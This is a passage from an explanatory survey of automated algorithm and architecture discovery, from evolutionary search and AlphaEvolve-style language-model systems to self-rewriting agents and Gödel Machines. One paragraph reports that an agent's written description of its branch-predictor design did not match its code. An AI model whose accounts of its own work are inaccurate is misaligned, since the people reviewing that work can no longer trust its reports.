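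The search therefore learned what some of the predictions should represent and how to use them. People fixed the agent's kinds of output, the way it measures its distance from the targets, the design of both networks, the training environments and the meta-network's training method. In toy environments, an earlier system, described in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had developed its own alternative to predictions of future reward, and the rule it learned there also worked on Atari games.

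Disco57, the version trained on 57 Atari games, outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on those games. According to a 2026 set of notes on the paper, its typical score was 13.86, where 1 is the score of a human reference player. Its success in environments it was not trained on, such as ProcGen and Crafter, is better evidence that the rule is general. Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods may lead the design of such algorithms in future.

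DiscoRL is the strongest result here for automated discovery, but it provides little evidence about building blocks. The search had no population of rules to recombine, and the rule it produced is spread across the weights of a network, so it has no obvious parts that another search could reuse.

### Did the finds improve the next search?

| Search | Primitives supplied | Size of the space | Cost | Best find | Did it improve the next search? |
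|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's recurrent cell | Addition, multiplication, four activation functions, memory variables | 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | Up to 15,000 trained networks | Perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 | No |
| AmoebaNet | Eight layer operations in a fixed stack of cells | 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 450 GPUs for a week | 83.9% on ImageNet | No |
| AutoML-Zero | 65 mathematical operations, three functions | No fixed limit | 10,000 processes for about five days | 84.06%, compared with 82.22% | As a starting point, chosen by people |
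| Lion | AdamW and a list of mathematical functions | Infinite | About 3,000 days on one of Google's TPU chips | An optimizer with half of AdamW's stored averages | As a starting point for further runs |
| DiscoRL | Agent outputs, network designs, 57 games | Continuous weights | About 600 million steps per game | Best score on Atari | No |

To save time, the AutoML-Zero experiments on short training times started from the two-layer network that evolution had already found. Later gains therefore built on an earlier result, but the procedure that mutated and selected programs stayed the same.

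Zoph and Le came close to testing whether their search's output could improve the search itself. Their controller was an LSTM, and their search found a recurrent cell that beat the LSTM at language modelling. They could have rebuilt the controller with the new cell and compared it with the original, but they reported no such experiment. They trained the controller with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning rule from 1992 and the kind of component that DiscoRL was built to replace.

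## Language models as the source of new variants, 2022 to 2026

AutoML-Zero edited its programs at random. Most random edits to code do nothing or break it, which is one reason the search had to try so many programs. A language model trained on code can propose an edit that runs and has a purpose. In 2022, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues proposed using such a model to mutate programs, a method they called "evolution through large models".

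Suppose a program packs circles into a square by placing them on a grid. Randomly changing a plus to a minus will probably make the circles overlap, and the program will score zero. A language model can replace the grid with a hexagonal pattern and correct the line that computes the radii to match. Like a linkage-learning algorithm, it changes interdependent parts together, but it learned those dependencies from human-written code before the search began.

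Many of a language model's edits still fail. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) examined 495 requests that each asked a model for seven new circle-packing programs. Only 14.5% of the first programs in the replies were valid, but 9.1% of all first programs were better than their parent. More than 60% of the valid ones were therefore improvements, a rate that a random operator could hardly match on code of this kind.

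Altenberg argued that selection helps only if better parents tend to have better offspring. But a language model may write good offspring from its training alone, whichever parents are in the prompt. If so, selecting parents carefully adds little. Researchers disagree about how much selection adds.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch showed in 2023 that the method could find new mathematics. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes FunSearch as keeping a database of programs and putting high-scoring ones into the model's prompt. FunSearch found new constructions in combinatorics and a new rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. Its successor, announced in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), can evolve whole programs rather than the single function that FunSearch evolved.

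A user gives AlphaEvolve a problem statement, a starting program, which is often naive, and an evaluator. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a parent program from its archive, along with other programs that may contain useful ideas.
2. It writes a prompt containing the problem statement, the programs and their scores.
3. A language model replies with changes to the parent's code. Google DeepMind used the fast Gemini Flash to try many ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro for better ones.
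4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. If the program is correct and ranks highly enough, the system adds it to the archive, where it can become a parent.

The archive combines MAP-Elites with islands, which are populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the archive balances scores against differences in properties such as program length. This guards against the hitchhiking seen in the Royal Road experiments.

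For mathematical problems, the evolved program often runs its own search. A circle-packing program may start from a rough arrangement and spend several minutes improving it with a standard numerical optimizer. The language model therefore searches for a good search program, and the optimizer makes the fine adjustments.

### AlphaEvolve's mathematical results

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the school method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using that method at two levels gives 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve started from the skeleton of a program that looks for such methods by gradient descent and improved it through 15 mutations, and the improved program found the 48 products.

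AlphaEvolve also arranged 593 spheres around a central sphere in 11 dimensions so that all of them touch it without overlapping. The previous record was 592. Google DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 open problems and reports that it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) then applied it to 67 problems. Google has also used it on its data centres, chips and training code.

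Cheaper systems have since passed several of AlphaEvolve's results. AlphaEvolve packed 26 circles into a unit square with radii summing to 2.63586. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reached 2.63598 with an open-source system that tested only 150 programs. TurboEvolve raised AlphaEvolve's bound from 0.8962 to 0.9367 in an inequality about how functions overlap with shifted copies of themselves. AlphaEvolve still has the better bound in a related inequality where lower is better, with 1.5053 compared to TurboEvolve's 1.5073.

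### Random sampling as a baseline

These results show that the systems work, but the language model might have done as well without evolution. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, and Gideoni did part of the work there as an intern.

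Random sampling sends the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates 20 programs, then puts three that ran successfully, with their scores, into the prompt for the next 20. It picks those three at random, regardless of score. After ten rounds it starts over.

Each method had 20 dollars per problem to spend on Gemini 2.5 models, and all received prompts with minimal expert advice.

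| Problem (better direction) | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (low) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (high) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (low) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
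| Erdős minimum overlap (low) | 0.3809 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (high) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distance ratio for 16 points (low) | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (high) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (high) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
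| Packing 26 circles (high) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six, two of which were ties. On three more problems, none of the methods run on a 20-dollar budget reached even the record that stood before AlphaEvolve. The test shows that ShinkaEvolve's extra components didn't improve results enough at this budget to justify the added complexity. It is weaker evidence about runs long enough to approach the records on the harder problems, and it included only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

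Gideoni and colleagues expect the result to hold at much larger budgets. They cite a 2026 study by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs on a budget of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

The baselines also did well on other kinds of problem. On ten programming contests that call for good approximate solutions, each method wrote 50 programs, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In six of ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions. In designing agents for a mathematics exam, ShinkaEvolve and random sampling were about equal, and both did worse than asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

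### Evidence that evolution adds something

ShinkaEvolve's developers had reached a different conclusion in their own tests. Their system chooses parents by score but also favours programs with few offspring. The chance of choosing program i is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(F_i - F_{\text{median}})}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+N_i},$$

where F is the score, N is the number of offspring so far and λ sets how strongly the score counts. Suppose three programs score 1, 2 and 3, the best already has nine offspring, the others have none, and λ is 3. The best program is then chosen only about 15% of the time, and the middle one about 78%. This prevents the search from spending its whole budget on variants of its current leader.

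Lange and colleagues compared this rule with two alternatives on circle packing. Always editing the starting program, with no feedback, did worst. Always editing the best program so far led to quick improvement that then stalled, while the weighted rule kept improving. Rejecting programs too similar to earlier ones also helped a good deal.

Pirazzini and Lange (2026) made a more recent comparison in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*. Least squares is the standard way to fit a linear relationship to data, and they wanted to solve such problems faster at a required accuracy. They ran ShinkaEvolve and random sampling with the same starting program, prompt and language models, and each produced 200 programs. On one task, ShinkaEvolve's best program ran 1.71 times as fast as the starting program, compared with 1.48 times for random sampling's best. ShinkaEvolve's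 program was therefore about 16% faster than random sampling's, and on a second task the difference was 15%.

They also split the 200 programs among several shorter evolutionary runs. On the first task, ten runs of 20 programs did about as well as a single long run. On the second, the better result from two 100-program runs was about 7% slower than the result of random sampling. Evolution therefore had an advantage on these tasks, but the advantage was smaller than the variation between ways of running it.

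TurboEvolve's tests control budgets the most carefully, but they compare evolutionary systems only with each other. Yang and colleagues gave TurboEvolve and three other systems equal budgets on eight tasks, using two Gemini models and five runs for each combination. TurboEvolve had the best result in 15 of the 16 pairings of task and model. The tests show that some evolutionary systems use their budgets better than others, but not whether evolution does better than other methods.

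Part of TurboEvolve's advantage comes from requesting up to seven different programs in one reply, while its main competitor, OpenEvolve, requests one at a time. When the model writes several programs in one reply, it can make each differ from the ones before it. Yang and colleagues tested this by replacing each joint request with separate requests that used the same parents. With about 800 programs in each case, the average bound on the uncertainty inequality worsened from 0.3306 to 0.3474. Selection worked the same way in both versions, so the gain came from the variation operator.

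### Why the studies disagree

The studies use different random-sampling baselines. In the ShinkaEvolve and least-squares studies, the baseline edits the same starting program many times, which ties every candidate to one design. Gideoni and colleagues' baseline writes each program from scratch. It always used Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve sometimes used cheaper models and often edited part of a program instead of rewriting it. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that these partial edits slow ShinkaEvolve down when the budget is small.

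Prompts can favour one method over another. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing includes the best known result and advice such as placing circles at the corners and using a particular optimizer. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs. With a minimal prompt, it did so in one of three. Three runs are too few to measure the effect well, but the default prompt lowered the scores of both baselines, from 2.632 to 2.626 for random sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that the advice was written to correct errors ShinkaEvolve tends to make.

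Pirazzini and Lange found an even stronger effect in their least-squares study. When they gave random sampling a basic starting program and less background, it never improved on that program. With a better starting program and a fuller prompt, it produced large gains on the same tasks.

Differences in budget explain less of the disagreement. A least-squares run cost about ten dollars, half of what Gideoni and colleagues allowed for each problem. Their baselines also still performed well when they measured the budget in programs instead of dollars.

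The kind of problem probably matters more. On the uncertainty inequality and the 16-point problem, every method reached the same value, so a better search had nothing left to gain. The running time of a least-squares solver can fall in several separate steps. In one case that Pirazzini and Lange analyzed, evolution had changed the stopping rule, how the program samples the data, the sample size and various details of the code. A search can keep one of these improvements and then add the next, while a single fresh sample has to include them all. Accumulating improvements should help most on problems like this. But the programming contests also reward gradual improvement, and the baselines won most of those, so the type of problem doesn't fully explain the results either.

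### Several parents in one prompt

A prompt that contains several programs is the closest equivalent to crossover in these systems. ShinkaEvolve sometimes asks the model to combine two programs. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) avoid splicing code directly in *CodeEvolve* because finding compatible regions in two different programs and merging them often goes wrong. Instead, the model receives one parent to edit and several others as "inspirations", and works their ideas into the parent. Because the model can adapt a piece of code to fit its new place, this avoids the difficulty O'Reilly and Oppacher raised, that a piece loses its value when it is moved.

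It is less clear whether the combination itself helps. CodeEvolve did better than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems under matched conditions. Assumpção and colleagues removed its components in turn and concluded that the best results came from the interaction between components rather than from any single operator. ShinkaEvolve's published tests cover the choice of parents and models and the filter for similar programs, but not its crossover prompt.

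Gideoni and colleagues' two baselines provide some indirect evidence. Sequential sampling includes three earlier programs in the prompt, while random sampling includes none. Sequential sampling was better on four of the nine problems, worse on two and equal on three, so earlier programs can be useful even when they aren't selected for their scores. Testing whether selected partners are better than unselected ones would require running Jones's headless chicken test on a language model, keeping the parent and replacing the inspirations with working programs chosen at random.

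### What happens during a run

The best score doesn't show how a search reached it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, on six mathematical problems and ten programming contests, with 100 iterations per run.

The median line of descent from the starting program to the best one had only six steps on the mathematical problems and four on the contests. The rest of each run went mostly into branches that contributed nothing to the final program. Changes did accumulate, but much less than 100 iterations might suggest.

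The systems also re-added code they had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of the lines that edits added were identical to lines previously deleted in the same lineage. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The median gap between deleting a line and restoring it was five iterations.

The most common edits changed numerical settings, but edits that reorganised the algorithm, made it more efficient or brought in an outside software library were more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numbers with Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses past results to choose which settings to try next. With 24 evaluations, tuning matched or beat the run's final result for 13 of 15 programs. In one case the run had ended at 0.521, and tuning an earlier program gave 0.886.

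So on these problems a conventional optimizer could often have replaced the later part of the search. But in the least-squares study, which ran the search from the beginning, evolution beat two tuning methods with the same number of evaluations. Tuning could adjust only the options the researchers had listed, while the language model could rewrite the program. Tuning the evolved program afterwards made it another 11% faster. The two results are compatible if the language model is most useful for finding a new design and ordinary tuning is a more efficient way to finish it.

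Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 cases in which a run had reached a new best score and gave a model the prompt that led to each one ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the median new program scored 76% as much as the original. A typical reply to the prompt could therefore achieve much of the breakthrough. The test doesn't separate the contribution of the earlier programs in the prompt from that of the model's existing knowledge.

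### Learned primitives and chosen formulations

AutoML-Zero's designers listed 65 operations, but a search with a language model needs no such list because the model has learned optimizers, data structures and algorithms from its training data. ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing program, for instance, combines a spiral starting pattern, a standard gradient-based optimizer and simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts worse solutions to escape local optima. Pirazzini and Lange say that the algorithms in their study often recombine techniques experts already know, and that a genuinely new high-level algorithm remains hard to find.

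If the model's knowledge is the limit, adding knowledge should help more than extra rounds of evolution. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, used an open version of AlphaEvolve to improve a program that predicts the properties of molecules. After 100 iterations the score rose only from 0.791 to 0.797, and the best program came from the first generation. When they added a step that searches the scientific literature for ideas, the score reached 0.815. AgenticEvolve instead lets the model run its own experiments between official evaluations. On two tasks and with three models, it outperformed an otherwise identical version without experiments.

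People still define the search problem, and this can matter more than the search method. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each has a distance from zero beyond which it is never negative. The product of these two distances can never be smaller than some constant, and every suitable function gives an upper bound on that constant. In AlphaEvolve's formulation, a program picks three coefficients that define the function. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

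Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation by hand, allowing seven coefficients instead of three and rescaling the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. All three methods they tested reached a bound of 0.3482 for the same 20 dollars. The reformulation lowered the bound about twenty times as much as the search had.

A stronger model may take over some of this work if the evaluator allows it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, TurboEvolve's best bound on the same inequality improved from 0.3521 with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.3288 with Gemini 3 Flash, using the same prompts and evaluator. OpenEvolve's improved from 0.3581 to 0.3344 with the same change of model. The newer model probably wrote programs that tried a wider class of functions. For both systems, changing the model lowered the bound more than switching from OpenEvolve to TurboEvolve did.

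But someone still has to write an evaluator that lets the search vary the right things. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding hidden constraints and adjusting what the system rewarded before it produced valid solutions.

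## Whose ideas the discovered architectures and algorithms contain

A language model brings human ideas into a search even when nobody has listed the primitives. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to count these ideas in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. Their system, ASI-Arch, ran 1,773 experiments on one kind of neural-network layer. They then had a language model trace the components of each design to a source.

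The layers perform linear attention. A standard transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much work. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier words, so the work only doubles. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a linear-attention layer that people had designed.

### What ASI-Arch found

Before the search, the researchers condensed about 100 papers on linear attention into a digest of about 150 entries, each describing an algorithm and the situation it suits. For each new design, the system picks a parent from the ten best designs so far and four more examples from the next forty. A language model writes the new layer and explains the reasoning behind it. The system trains a small, 20-million-parameter version, and another model analyses the results. The next prompt includes the three digest entries that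 best match the weaknesses in that analysis.

A design's score gives equal weight to its training loss, its benchmark results, and a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance. Of the 1,773 designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of these with 340 million parameters and kept the 105 that outperformed the human-designed baselines at that size. They then trained five with 1.3 billion parameters.

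| Layer | Designer | Average of 14 tests | Average of the 6 tests not used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | People | 51.04 | 44.74 |
| Gated DeltaNet | People | 50.46 | 44.28 |
| Mamba2 | People | 51.38 | 44.61 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | ASI-Arch | 52.01 | 44.99 |
| HierGateNet | ASI-Arch | 51.79 | 45.40 |
| ContentSharpRouter | ASI-Arch | 51.61 | 45.19 |
| PathGateFusionNet | ASI-Arch | 51.48 | 44.63 |
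| AdaMultiPathGateNet | ASI-Arch | 51.11 | 44.93 |

The best design gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2. On the six tests that the search had not used, it gained only 0.25. Scores on individual tests also vary a lot. Gated DeltaNet scores 6.6 points below DeltaNet on a set of yes-or-no questions, which alone lowers its 14-test average by 0.47 points.

Most of the 105 designs have "gate", "fusion" or "router" in their names. The finalists send the input along several paths, such as a convolution for nearby words and DeltaNet's rule for distant ones, and use gates to set how much of each path to keep. A gate multiplies a signal by a number between 0 and 1, as in the LSTM. In some of the finalists the paths share a total weight of 1, so if one path gets 0.9, the others share 0.1. The best design gives each path its own gate, so two paths can both get 0.9. Gates, convolutions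 and the DeltaNet rule were all familiar, and the search contributed their arrangement.

The arrangement has some value beyond DeltaNet. ASI-Arch summarised its best designs as rules about routing, gating and stability, then applied them to three other human-designed layers. The selected variants gained 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points, with the largest gain on the layer most similar to DeltaNet. But the search didn't build long chains of improvements. About 78% of the kept designs found after the first 900 experiments had a parent from those 900.

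### Counting the sources of ideas

| Source of the idea, according to an LLM | All designs | The 105 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers in the digest | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| The system's own earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| Neither | 10.1% | 6.6% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that human knowledge was indispensable and that the best designs relied more on experimental results than the other designs did. Later designs had more results to draw on, but this probably explains little of the difference, because ASI-Arch found the best designs at a nearly steady rate throughout the run.

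The labels are a poor measure of invention. A component counts as original if it came from the model rather than the digest or earlier experiments. But the models were trained on far more than 100 papers, so a mechanism reproduced from a paper outside those 100 would also count as original.

Ideas from earlier experiments are just as hard to classify, because those experiments tested designs that already contained ideas from the digest. If the ideas from experiments originally came from the papers and the model in the same proportions as the rest, about 84% of all ideas would come from the papers and 16% from the model. The experiments did show which ideas work well together, but labeling each component's origin doesn't measure that contribution.

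In a later test, GPT-5.5 with Deep Research compiled the digest instead of the researchers. After 120 results, the best design scored 2.55 out of 3. Two runs with the original digest reached 2.52 and 2.43, so the change of digest made no detectable difference. People therefore don't have to prepare the digest, but they still wrote the papers that went into it. A run with no digest would be more informative, although the model would still know much of the literature from its training.

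### Automatic tests of novelty

Other researchers have measured novelty from the code. In *From Memorization to Creativity*, Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) had a language model write image classifiers and fine-tuned it on the best ones for 22 rounds. The classifiers' average accuracy after one pass through the training data rose from 28% to 49%, and the researchers added 455 "novel" networks to the training set.

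A network counted as novel if its code overlapped by less than about 90% with every example in the training set and every earlier network from the same round. Overlap is the number of short code fragments that two programs share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. If two programs have 100 fragments each and share 94, the overlap is 94/106, or 89%, so the second program counts as novel. The prompt allowed only standard operations such as convolution and pooling, so the 455 networks are new arrangements of familiar layers.

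Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures*, point out that different code can implement the same architecture. Their system therefore also compares the language models' explanations of their designs and 21 measurements of each network, including how it responds to sample inputs before training. This is a better test of novelty, but it compares a design only with others in the same search, so people may already have thought of a design that scores high.

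### One novel policy in 72

In *ArchEval v0.5*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared agents' designs with mechanisms that people already use. Their benchmark has 20 problems in computer architecture, the design of processors and memory systems. Six require the agent to write a policy as code, such as one that chooses which data to keep in a cache, the small, fast memory near a processor. Four agents attempted each of these six with three levels of help, producing 72 submissions. A submission counted as novel only if it did more than combine up to three known policies and adjust their settings.

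Only one submission, from GPT-5.5, met that standard. It was a policy for choosing which item to remove from a full cache. The usual policy removes the item that has gone unused for longest. GPT-5.5's policy instead scrambled several addresses into a number for each item and removed the item with the highest number, with adjustments for neighbouring data and busy parts of the cache. It performed only 0.91 times as well as the usual policy because it ignored how recently the processor had used each item.

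GPT-5.5 wrote this policy in the setting without a simulator, so it couldn't test the idea and drop it. With a simulator and repeated feedback, its designs averaged 1.74 times the baseline over all 20 problems. Combining and tuning known mechanisms was useful, even though it produced nothing the judge considered new.

The count of one in 72 depends heavily on how one defines and judges novelty. Gemma 4 31B assigned the labels and was also one of the four agents in the test. The limit of three known policies is arbitrary, and removing items at random is an old policy, so a stricter judge might have found no novel submissions. Each agent also had only one run per problem and setting.

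Wang and colleagues also found that an agent's explanation of its design can be wrong. In one case, Gemma's document described a branch predictor with a single table of past results, but the code combined two predictors and a third component that chose between them. ASI-Arch's tally of the most common components could contain the same kind of error, because it came from the models' explanations.

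### The algorithms of autumn 2026

A preference for familiar ideas has not prevented major discoveries. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999 and which many results in complexity theory assumed.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions. Each condition involves three variables, for example "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every combination takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup>. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he writes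 with Bill Gasarch. With m conditions, OpenAI's algorithm takes

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{\,O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps. The fraction log log n/√(log n) shrinks towards zero, so for any c the exponent eventually falls below cn. It shrinks very slowly, however. With logarithms to base 2 and constant factors ignored, the fraction is 1 at 65,536 variables and doesn't fall to one half until there are about 10<sup>77</sup>. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical solvers use.

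Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The proof also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This short account describes no population or archive of candidates, so the discovery is evidence of what language models can find, but not of what evolution adds.

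Several of the paper's 92 references concern the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, and others concern the rank of tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of dimensions. In a 2024 paper on the list, Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski proved that a conjecture about tensors and a conjecture about the difficulty of a problem called set cover cannot both be true. People had therefore already connected tensors with the limits of exponential-time algorithms. The references suggest that the algorithm is a new combination of existing mathematics, though a reference list doesn't show where the model got its ideas.

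The independent discovery at OpenAI suggests the same thing. When two groups of people make the same discovery at about the same time, the pieces they needed were often already available. That may be true here too, although similar training could also have led both models to the same idea. If the pieces were available, human experts hadn't managed to combine them.

In *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow discusses the more than 700 manuscripts that OpenAI had released earlier that month. One gives a method for multiplying two n × n matrices in about n<sup>2.25</sup> steps. The best earlier method took about n<sup>2.37</sup>, and AlphaEvolve's method with 48 multiplications takes about n<sup>2.79</sup> when applied repeatedly to larger matrices. There is also a Lean version of the proof of OpenAI's result.

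The system solved fewer than 10% of the problems that OpenAI gave it. The unsolved problems may need new techniques, or they may just need longer arguments that use known techniques.

It will take time to identify the new ideas in these proofs, partly because OpenAI's papers are badly written, according to many readers. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls checking every step of a difficult proof as a student in 1985 and then being unable to explain its intuition. A check in Lean likewise shows that the steps are correct without identifying the main idea. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result within days, which should make comparison with earlier work easier.

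### Can an experiment tell recombination from invention?

AutoML-Zero's search started with 65 known operations, so its designers could tell when it had found a technique that wasn't among them. Nobody can make a similar list of what a language model starts with.

The system in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) starts with a simple but complete program, in which a neural network controls an evolutionary optimizer, and with code for training and testing it. The paper describes the system as evolving an optimizer "from zero", but "zero" means only that the first program was weak. DeepSeek-V4-Pro edits the program and records knowledge about the type of problem. The final programs outperformed recent human-designed methods in three areas of optimization.

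"Without human-supplied primitives" can mean that nobody restricted the search to a list of operations, which is largely true of ASI-Arch and of Yu and colleagues' system. It can also mean that the variation operator contains no human knowledge of the subject. AutoML-Zero's random edits come close to meeting this second standard, but a language model trained on human text can't. Human mathematicians don't meet it either, so failing to meet it doesn't show that a system can't invent.

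One way to test for invention would be to train a model only on text written before a mechanism such as gates existed, then give it the problem that gates solved. If the model came up with gates, it could not have remembered them. The experiment would be expensive, and older text might be too scarce to train a capable model. Removing all the entries on gates from ASI-Arch's digest would be much cheaper, but the model would still know about gates from its training.

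A successful test of this kind would rule out memory but not recombination. A gate combines multiplication with a function that limits a number to the range from 0 to 1, just as any program combines the instructions of its language and any formal proof combines rules of inference. The difference between recombination and invention is therefore better treated as a matter of degree.

DreamCoder's way of choosing library functions suggests how to measure whether a discovery is an invention or a recombination of known parts. With "square" in the library, x⁴ is a very short program, so it is a recombination. An invention would take a long program to express in the existing library, but once stored it would shorten many later solutions. Researchers who know the library can measure both the program's length and how much it shortens later solutions. For a language model, they could instead run an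 older model on the same problem many times and count how often its solutions use the same mechanism. This would be only a rough substitute, because an older model might contain the parts but be unable to combine them.

By this measure, ASI-Arch's gated designs probably contain little invention, since they are short combinations of standard parts. The 3-SAT algorithm is a stronger candidate for invention because experts had missed it for 27 years, but its usefulness as a component is still unclear. Bernardo Subercaseaux has already used it to derive a faster simulation of nondeterministic Turing machines, theoretical computers that can follow many possible paths at once. The algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

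Fortnow expects AI to fail to resolve whether P equals NP, which he thinks requires new techniques. The question is roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he compares using language models on it to "getting many cavemen working together to get to the moon". A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that people eventually solved other seemingly hopeless problems, such as the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres, by developing new techniques.

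Fortnow's record gives the reader some support. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and he now admits he failed to imagine it would find proofs itself. If an AI system settled P versus NP, that would be strong evidence against his view. Continued failure would show little about whether AI can invent, because people have also failed to solve the problem for more than 50 years.

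## Agents that rewrite their own code, 2023 to 2026

A coding agent consists of a base model, which is a trained language model, and a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools around that model. Because the scaffold is software, an agent that can repair other people's programs can also edit its own scaffold, and the edited agent can make the next edit. These edits can make the agent better at programming, whereas finding a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not make a model better at finding algorithms.

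In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues built the Self-Taught Optimizer, a short program that asks a language model to improve a piece of code, and gave it its own code to improve. Many similar systems followed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates systems that change the scaffold from those that retrain the model. Scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to undo, while retraining is slower but its gains last and carry over to many tasks. The best-documented self-rewriting agents change only the scaffold.

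### From proof to testing

The standard for such systems is much older than language models. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. It starts with two parts, an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the rewards, whatever is known about the environment, and the program's own initial code. The program's goal at time t is to maximise the reward it can expect over the rest of its life,

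$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right],$$

where r(τ) is the reward at step τ and T is the last step. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. Once it finds both, it carries out the rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

While the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching for other rewrites. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected total from 100 to 105, but the unchanged program would soon find a different rewrite worth 110. The machine can't prove that making the first rewrite is better than continuing to search, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is the best one available, given its axioms and its initial proof search method, so it can't get stuck on a small improvement that blocks a larger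 one.

This guarantee covers only what the machine can prove. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even with unlimited computing power the machine would miss some useful rewrites. A real machine would also miss every rewrite whose proof takes too long to find.

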